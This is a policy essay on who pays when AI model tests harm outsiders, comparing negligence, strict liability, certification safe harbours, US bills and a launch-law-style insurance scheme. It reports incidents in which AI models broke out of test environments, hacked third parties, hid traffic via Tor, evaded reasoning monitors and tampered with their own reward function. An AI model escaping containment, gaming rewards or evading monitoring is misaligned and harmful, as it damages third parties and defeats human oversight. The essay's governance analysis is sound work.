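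The argument about legal costs does apply to tests. In the opening example, a careful developer under strict liability expects to pay $1 million in damages. If half goes to lawyers and administration, outsiders get only $500,000. A scheme as efficient as the vaccine programme would pay them $850,000.

### When somebody else runs the test

Ball's distinction between a developer's own use and misuse by others is clear when OpenAI tests its own model, but much less clear in the other cases where tests have harmed or could harm outsiders.

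| Who runs the test | Could a certified developer claim protection? |
|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | No |
| A hired evaluator such as Irregular | Unclear, but probably not if the developer ordered the test |
| A government body such as AISI | Perhaps, if leaving internet access open counts as misuse |
| An independent researcher with an ordinary account | Probably, if the researcher was misusing the model |

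The last row matters most for victims. In the earlier example, a researcher with $40,000 in savings accidentally made a shopping agent cancel $300,000 of orders. Under ordinary negligence law, the shop could try to prove that the developer had been careless too. Under Ball's plan, proof of ordinary carelessness might no longer be enough, in which case the shop could recover only the researcher's savings. A law based on the plan should treat a test as the developer's own use if the developer commissions it or switches off safeguards for it.

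Annual audits are also too infrequent for tests. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to check that the test environment is sealed before every evaluation, because one wrong setting can unseal it even after a year of good practice. Still, the certificate could make developers more careful if the standards covered testing. A developer that lost its certificate after a bad test would also lose its protection against customer misuse claims, which might be worth far more to it than the damages from the test.

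### Which tests get run

In the opening example, a developer that can pay the whole loss takes the $2 million containment step under either negligence or strict liability. Outsiders bear the remaining $1 million of expected loss under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

That $1 million can change whether the developer runs a test, but not how carefully it runs it. Economists call how often someone does an activity the activity level. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the defendant took care, and seldom whether it should have done the activity less often. A developer that ran 20 such tests a year, all with proper containment, could leave outsiders with $20 million of expected losses and never be found negligent.

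| Invented test | Worth to the developer | Worth to the public | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a major new model for hacking ability | $5m | $5m | Runs | Runs |
| Looks for a danger that mainly threatens outsiders | $2.5m | $5m | Runs | Cancelled |
| Produces a high score for an advertisement | $2.5m | Nothing | Runs | Cancelled |
| Repeats another lab's test to confirm its findings | $1m | $5m | Cancelled | Cancelled |

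*Each test costs $2 million to contain and leaves $1 million of expected loss to outsiders. The developer can pay any judgment.*

Unlike negligence, strict liability stops the advertising test, which costs $3 million in expected damage and spending for a benefit of $2.5 million. But it also stops the second test, which is worth $7.5 million in all. Without a subsidy or a legal duty, a developer would not run the fourth test under either rule, although it is worth twice what it costs.

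The table covers only the test itself, which makes strict liability look worse than it would be under the model bill. The bill would also make developers strictly liable for catastrophes after release, so they would gain more from finding dangers early. If the second test helped the developer avoid $1 million in expected damages later, the test would be worth $3.5 million to the developer, which would then run it. Strict liability for tests alone would be a worse policy because the developer would pay for harm from testing without this added benefit from finding dangers.

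Ball's plan has the opposite effect. Certification protects a developer from most lawsuits over customer misuse, so the developer gains less from discovering how customers might misuse a model. Suppose $1 million of the second test's $2.5 million value came from avoiding such lawsuits. A certified developer would value the test at $1.5 million, less than the containment costs, and would cancel it even under a negligence rule. The private regulators would therefore have to require these tests.

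### Reasons not to look, or not to tell

Some opponents of relying on liability fear that developers will avoid looking for dangers or hide the ones they find. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls a system based only on after-the-fact liability "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because society depends on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or credible outside experts to make sure that developers investigate properly.

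This fear is reasonable, and the Hugging Face case supports it. OpenAI's technical report contains much of the evidence a negligence lawyer would need, including the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the run continue. A more secretive company would have been harder to sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that, in principle, encourages companies to be fully open. Kierans and colleagues argue instead that transparency already reduces the liability of responsible developers. That may be true, but only for developers whose records show good precautions rather than ignored warnings.

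Strict liability gives a developer less reason to hide evidence of carelessness, since it owes damages anyway, and more reason to hide evidence that its model caused the harm, because that is nearly all a victim has to prove. The developer would therefore have less to fear from an honest investigation of a known accident, but more to fear from revealing one that nobody has noticed, like Anthropic's January intrusion. Immunity could get unnoticed accidents reported, but victims would learn what had happened and be unable to claim for it. A legal duty to report would be better for victims because it would leave their claims intact.

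### The case against early safe harbours

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, argues against giving developers a safe harbour this early because nobody yet knows which precautions work. If a law protects every developer that meets today's standard, and that standard is weak, it protects developers with weak practices and gives them little financial reason to improve.

A developer could have met a respectable certification standard in June 2026 and still broken into another company in July. A certifier might have approved testing hacking ability with the filters off, which was common among developers, and with open internet access, which AISI considered an acceptable risk. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have looked like a sensible precaution, but Anthropic later found that this type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack.

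Ball's private regulators would probably respond faster than courts. He could argue that they would update their standards within weeks, while a court might take years to decide one case. But a quick update only protects people from future harm. It doesn't help those already harmed, because the safe harbour has removed their claims.

Ball's basic plan avoids this problem for a developer's own tests, because it leaves those claims in place. One of his variations might not. It would replace full immunity for misuse with a presumption that certified developers had taken reasonable care, and he suggests that this could cover all tort claims. If those included claims over tests, Hugging Face would have to overcome the presumption to win. Ball also suggests limiting full protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. With that limit, a state could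 adopt his protection for smaller misuse cases and the Future of Life Institute's strict liability for catastrophes.

### Bills in Congress and the states

No US bill is known to deal specifically with compensation for harm done during AI tests. Several bills would affect compensation claims for such harm, but none of those in the table has reportedly become law.

| Bill | Likely effect on a claim over a test | Status |
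|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate) | Makes it easier to sue over hacking by agents | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (House) | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft, 7 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (Senate) | Allows product liability claims | Introduced 29 September 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Act (Illinois) | Blocks some claims over very large disasters | Introduced 4 February 2026 |

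The AI Agent Accountability Act would have helped Hugging Face most. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the bill (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to 葉 (2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

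A company that runs hacking tests knows that its agents may be able to hack, so a case would depend on its safeguards. With the model's own refusals switched off, those would be containment and monitoring. Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in. It could also claim its investigation costs, which the Act already covers, and so avoid the rule against recovering purely financial loss. The test is close to negligence, but the prospect of prosecution could make labs much less willing to publish reports like OpenAI's. Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

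At a Senate hearing the day before, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley's narrower plan focused on reckless design and deployment. Most of the other Republicans there were more worried about falling behind China.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act as a draft meant to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. The older AI LEAD Act treats AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* says the Act's definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use, so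 the Act might cover a model that its developer has never sold. That summary also refers to harm to businesses, which the EU's product liability rules leave out.

The Illinois bill takes nearly the opposite approach to the Future of Life Institute's. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that critical harms include the death or serious injury of 100 people and $1 billion of property damage. A developer could therefore be immune in one state for a disaster that would make it strictly liable in another.

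The Illinois protection also seems to go further than Ball's, because the bill's synopsis does not limit it to misuse by customers. If a careless but not reckless test killed 100 people, their families could sue under Ball's proposal but apparently not under the Illinois bill. Publishing two documents is very little to require in return for that protection, since neither would show that anyone had sealed the test network.

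Other federal proposals focus on prevention. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). It would also require companies to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*). Those records could help a victim prove which model caused the damage, if the victim could obtain them. In September, senators were discussing a federal duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

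States have so far passed milder laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest made little progress while those closer to existing industry practice became law. This suggests that uncapped strict liability would be hard to pass, although the study ends a month before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face.

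## A launch-style scheme applied to AI tests

No bill in Congress or the states is known to set aside money for outsiders harmed by an AI test, as launch law can for people hit by falling debris. The hypothetical scheme described here shows how a legislature might adapt launch law to do that. It requires $100 million of insurance, close to the average for a US launch in 2012, and adds $1 billion of government coverage above that.

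### Which tests would need cover

The scheme depends on what a model could do if its containment failed. A rule covering only tests with internet access would have missed most of the 2026 break-ins, because OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their models were cut off from the internet. A developer or evaluator would need cover before letting a model run code if the model can probably break into computer systems and lacks some of the released version's safeguards. Nobody knows exactly what a new model can do before testing it, so the regulator would assume that it is at least as capable as the developer's previous one. People who only type prompts into a chat window would not need cover.

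The scheme would have to cover training too. OpenAI has said that its models misbehaved online during both training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and receives rewards for success, so a training run can endanger outsiders in the same way as a test. If the scheme left training out, an insurer could reject a claim by arguing that the agent had been in training when it broke in. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, quotes California's attorney general as saying that developers must prevent cyberattacks during "model testing and development" as well as after release.

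A launch company insures one flight at a time, but AI evaluators repeat hacking tests "many thousands of times", according to Anthropic. Authorising each run separately would be unworkable, so one authorisation would cover a campaign, meaning a named model in a named test environment for up to 90 days. A new model or a changed network setting would need a new check.

### How much cover

The regulator would estimate the possible loss, as the FAA does for launches. It could use transcripts of earlier tests, replays of dangerous runs in a sealed environment, and a list of everything the model could reach if one setting were wrong. Records of near misses would be especially useful. After the break-ins, Anthropic found several misconfigurations in its own test environments that models had used without compromising anything outside. Such records help a regulator estimate how often models get past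 a barrier, but are much less useful for estimating the worst damage a model could do afterwards.

Launch law's main threshold does not carry over well to AI tests. The FAA looks for the loss that a launch has a one in ten million chance of reaching. If a regulator applied that threshold separately to each of 100,000 independent test runs, there would be about a 1% chance that at least one caused a loss above the insured amount. To apply it to all 100,000 runs together, the regulator would have to estimate the loss that a single run has a one in a trillion chance of reaching, which nobody could do.

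The scheme therefore starts with a flat $100 million and would move to individual estimates as evidence improves. The FAA also learned from experience, and in 1996 it proposed general rules that mostly matched its existing practice.

Insurers quoted Trout annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. At those rates, $100 million of cover would cost $6 million to $10 million a year, which a leading developer could afford but a small non-profit evaluator could not.

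### Who buys the policy and who signs waivers

The developer would buy one policy that also protects the evaluator, the host and any government body involved, much as a launch policy protects contractors. The policy would pay for investigations, lost data and lost income, which a launch policy mostly leaves out.

Launch law doesn't require insurance that nobody sells at a reasonable cost. That exception would be dangerous for AI tests, since many insurers are trying to exclude AI altogether. If they offered only $20 million of cover, the government layer would start at $20 million instead of $100 million. It would be better to make the developer hold the missing $80 million in reserve.

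The developer, evaluator and host would waive claims against one another, except against a party that had skipped a required safety check. Weil and Arnold would leave such arrangements largely to the companies' own contracts, as long as outsiders keep their rights.

Launch law also makes customers sign waivers. This is reasonable for a satellite company that has chosen a rocket, but it would be unfair to chatbot users. OpenAI has reported that agents in its research environment sent training and evaluation data to other companies' services, and that it has been removing user images from hosting sites. Having an account did not make those users participants in a test, so the scheme would treat them as third parties.

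### When the government pays

The government would pay once the insurance had run out and either a court had found the developer liable or the regulator had approved a settlement. Congress would set the money aside beforehand, so that victims would not have to wait for a vote, as they might after a launch accident.

The main objection is that taxpayers would cover a risk that private companies take for profit. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that many scholars support no-fault compensation for AI harm, but far fewer want the state to fund all of it, except where a government is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. Tran doubts that commercial AI offers the clear public benefit that vaccines do.

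Public money is easier to justify for tests that look for dangers than for AI development in general, because the public gains from the findings. The illustration therefore limits the government layer to safety tests that the regulator has approved in advance and whose results it will see. Training runs and tests for advertising would need the insurance but get no public money. Developers would then have a reason to call everything a safety test, so the regulator would have to classify each test campaign before it starts.

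The government would also need to charge developers for its cover. At the insurers' quoted rate, $1 billion of private cover would cost $60 million to $100 million a year. The market price of the government's layer would probably be lower, because only a very large loss would reach it. But providing it for free would still give developers a benefit worth many millions of dollars and weaken their incentive to prevent large accidents.

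### What forfeits protection

A developer would lose its protection if its staff deliberately caused harm, lied to the regulator, skipped a required check, or let a run continue after an alarm without finding out what caused it.

Launch law withholds public money after wilful misconduct, but under this scheme the government would still pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer. The government's claim would have to rank behind the victims' claims. Suppose the developer has $500 million left, owes victims $1.9 billion and owes the government $1 billion. If the victims and the government shared the $500 million in proportion to their claims, the government would take about $172 million that could have gone to victims.

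### Three invented losses

In the first case, an agent breaks into one software company, which spends $4 million on investigation and repairs and loses $1 million in business. In the second, an agent damages a widely used program, and 3,000 businesses lose $50,000 each. In the third, an agent disrupts a regional power grid for several days.

| Loss to outsiders | Insurer pays | Government pays | Left with the developer |
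|---|---|---|---|
| $5m intrusion | $5m | Nothing | Nothing |
| $150m software outage | $100m | $50m | Nothing |
| $3bn infrastructure failure | $100m | $1bn | $1.9bn |

*The losses all happen during approved safety tests. The developer is liable for all of them, including purely financial losses, and has not forfeited protection.*

The $5 million loss probably most resembles the break-ins of 2026. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its models. If 100 of them each spent $50,000 checking their systems, the total would be $5 million. Insurance would pay all of it, so losses this small are not a reason for a government layer.

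Under the existing launch rules, the insurer and the government might owe nothing for the $150 million outage, because nobody is hurt and no equipment breaks. Changing the definition of damage would therefore help these victims much more than adding public money. They also need a simple claims process, because few businesses would sue over $50,000.

In the $3 billion case, insurance and public money cover about 37% of the loss. A very rich developer could pay the remaining $1.9 billion, but one with only $500 million would leave victims $1.4 billion short. If the insurer and the government paid claims as they arrived, a hospital that took a year to count its losses might find nothing left. The scheme would need to hold some money back and pay all victims the same share of their losses.

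Catastrophe bonds might fill part of the gap above both layers, as AI Frontiers suggests for extreme AI losses in general. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for the risk, $1.9 billion of bonds would cost the developer $95 million a year. No developer is likely to pay that voluntarily to cover a risk it could leave with outsiders, so the law would have to require it.

### Where launches and AI tests differ

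| | Rocket launch | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | FAA licence or permit | No equivalent US licence |
| Timing | A known launch window | Thousands of runs, some lasting more than a day |
| Possible victims | People near the flight path | Almost anyone online |
| Loss estimate | A physical model of falling debris | No accepted model |
| Discovery | Usually within minutes | Sometimes after months |
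| Victims abroad | A liability treaty | Ordinary national law |

The most serious difference for an insurer is that an AI test has no flight path. The FAA can move a launch away from a city and calculate how many fewer people would be in danger. A developer can't move its test away from other people's computers in the same way, because a model that gets online can reach a server on the other side of the world about as easily as one next door.

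Software can also keep spreading after it is released, unlike falling debris, which does its damage and stops. An insurer would struggle to estimate how many systems another package like the one Mythos 5 published might reach, because that depends on who downloads it. If a model damaged software that thousands of companies install automatically, a small change in how long the damaged version stayed online could greatly change the cost.

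An intrusion can go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic's January intrusion did. If the scheme for AI tests copied launch law's 30-day insurance period, after which the government may pay from the first dollar, taxpayers might have to pay for small intrusions that an insurer could easily have covered. The illustrated policy would therefore accept claims for three years after a test.

### Should a model's recklessness count?

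In its September review of the break-ins, Anthropic defined a model's recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In law, recklessness usually means that a person knew about a serious risk and ignored it. If the scheme treated a model's recklessness as the developer's misconduct, Anthropic would probably have lost its protection for the Mythos 5 break-in.

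There is a decent argument for making the developer pay rather than taxpayers. The developer trained the model, and taxpayers had no say in how. Training can make a model more reckless. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat at. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

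However, these tests are partly meant to find out whether a model is reckless. If the developer lost its protection because a test found recklessness, it would have a good reason not to test.

The rule would also make protection depend on luck. Anthropic's unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it usually continued when researchers replayed the run. Anthropic's training and test setup were the same each time, so it would make little sense for the company to keep its protection after one run and lose it after another.

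It is fairer to judge by what the staff knew. Anthropic had already described milder forms of this behaviour in its published reports on its models. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a system to search for login details. Anthropic also admits that its tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. After these warnings, running a stronger model behind one layer starts to look like a human failure, though perhaps only a careless one.

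Similar questions arise with training records. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. A developer should not lose its protection for an honest mistake of this kind, but it should if it ignored the warnings to meet a release date.

Under the scheme, a developer that had seen a model act recklessly would have to tell the regulator and strengthen containment before the next campaign. It would lose protection if it did neither. This could discourage developers from looking for such behavior, so the regulator would have to require the same basic tests of every developer.

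### Victims in another country

An intrusion in Australia shows what happens without a treaty. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI told the agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the model opened non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patient records.

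Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of the Australian Parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Australia was considering a police response and planning AI laws from 2027 that might make companies report such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). There were delays in Canberra too, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

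If a piece of an American rocket had hit the agency's office, Australia could have claimed from the US government without proving fault. It would have to sue OpenAI over the intrusion. An Australian court would first have to decide whether it had jurisdiction and which country's law applied. Tran expects both problems in cross-border AI cases generally. If Australia won, it might have to ask a California court to enforce the judgment. California courts will usually enforce a foreign award of damages, but not a foreign fine.

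A government can afford all this, but a small business in a poor country probably can't. Tran adds that some countries have weak courts and undeveloped insurance markets, so victims there may have no insurance of their own.

Compulsory insurance could cover victims anywhere, because the policy can simply promise to pay them. Public money is harder. With no treaty obliging the United States to compensate foreigners, Congress might reserve the $1 billion for Americans. Suppose $1.8 billion of the $3 billion infrastructure loss happened abroad:

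| Who can use the government layer | Share of US losses paid | Share of foreign losses paid |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37% | 37% |
| Americans only | 87% | 3% |

*The table counts only insurance and public money. Victims share the $100 million of insurance in proportion to their losses.*

The nuclear liability conventions offer one model for a treaty. Tran describes three layers of compensation under the Paris Convention: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from member states together. Victims claim from the reactor's operator, in the country where the accident happened.

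This scheme would be awkward to apply to AI. If an agent on a server in Ireland, run by a company in California, damages a hospital in Kenya, it is unclear where the accident happened. Countries without AI developers might also refuse to contribute to a shared fund for other countries' tests. Tran expects competition between the United States and China to make any agreement harder to reach.

The space treaty needs no shared fund because the launching state pays. An AI version could make a country liable for tests by its companies or on its territory. AISI's test would then involve both Britain, which ran it, and the United States, where the models' developers are based. But the countries with the leading developers would owe nearly all the money, so they would have the least reason to sign.

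### What could replace a flight path and a licence

Launches are insurable partly because of rules and equipment that AI testers could copy. A rocket's safety system can destroy it if it leaves its flight path. For an insurer, the closest equivalent to a flight path would be the boundaries that Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to set for each model, with live monitors to enforce them. These boundaries would limit where a model could do damage, but not how much damage it could do if the monitors failed.

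Activity records may be better evidence than rocket debris. A transcript can show every command a model ran, so an investigator doesn't have to reconstruct the accident from fragments. But the volume is enormous. In its wider search, Anthropic used an automated filter to reduce 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. A separate log of every connection to an outside system would be much quicker to check. Under the scheme, the evaluator would have to keep one and compare it with the permitted list each day.

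OpenAI already gives outsiders some of the information they would need. It maintains a public account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, and has published anonymised summaries of what its agents did. In September it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

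Still, OpenAI decides what to publish and when. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI says voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants compulsory reporting with a power to investigate serious incidents (LawAI (2026)). That seems right for a scheme that spends public money. Companies have promised independent audits under the White House's framework for developers, but Duball reports that the framework is not binding. Duball also reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees over allegations that they had shared confidential information with outside evaluators. A regulator that could demand the records would not have to rely on what a company chose to share.

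The nearest thing to a licence application is a safety case. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents to be compulsory before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. No US agency can block a training run the way the FAA can refuse a launch licence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, which would presumably include test environments.

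These measures could make an ordinary $5 million intrusion fairly insurable within a few years, because developers run enough tests to produce useful data. They would help much less with the $3 billion case, because even with a complete record of small accidents, insurers would have to guess how often an accident might bring down a power grid.

### Who has proposed borrowing from space law

Work on space law as a model for AI is at an early stage. An application on Manifund, a website where people seek funding for projects, proposes a year-long study of how lessons from commercial space law could apply to frontier AI. The applicant is a practising lawyer who specialises in EU AI Act compliance. The study would cover compulsory insurance, liability, audit rights and the duties of company boards.

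The applicant requests $28,000 for the first three months, including $22,000 for the researcher's salary. That would pay for a 40-page report, a monthly briefing, a public database and 15 to 20 interviews. The applicant expects to need another $70,000 to $85,000 for the remaining nine months, which would include a workshop and a final report. The application contains only plans, so it offers no tested scheme to compare with the illustration.

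It describes the space treaties and their history as "almost entirely unused" in AI governance. It argues that space companies and AI developers both work without clear territorial jurisdiction and can harm people who have no say in their decisions. The point about outsiders having no say is convincing, since people in Turks and Caicos had little influence over Starship's flight path. The jurisdiction point is weaker, because a rocket company launches from a known site under a national licence, and AI developers also have offices and bank accounts that a court can reach.

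The application is modeled on space law rather than nuclear or aviation law, partly because the nuclear and aviation industries have physical assets and clear national jurisdiction. But the launch industry has both too, and the FAA relies on them when it sets insurance requirements. The space treaties seem more useful than the general comparison, because they let one country claim compensation from another, and AI has no equivalent.

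Tran's paper addresses some of the same questions but draws on nuclear power, vaccines and finance instead of space law. Other legal scholars have examined how the space treaty would apply to satellites controlled by AI. That is a different problem, because the treaty already covers damage caused by a satellite, whoever or whatever controls it.

The Registration Convention, one of the treaties on the applicant's list, requires countries to register the objects they launch, which helps identify who owns them. A similar register of the internet addresses that test environments use could be an inexpensive first step. It could let a company trace strange traffic to a particular test, though it would not catch everything, since some of AISI's agents used Tor to hide their traffic.
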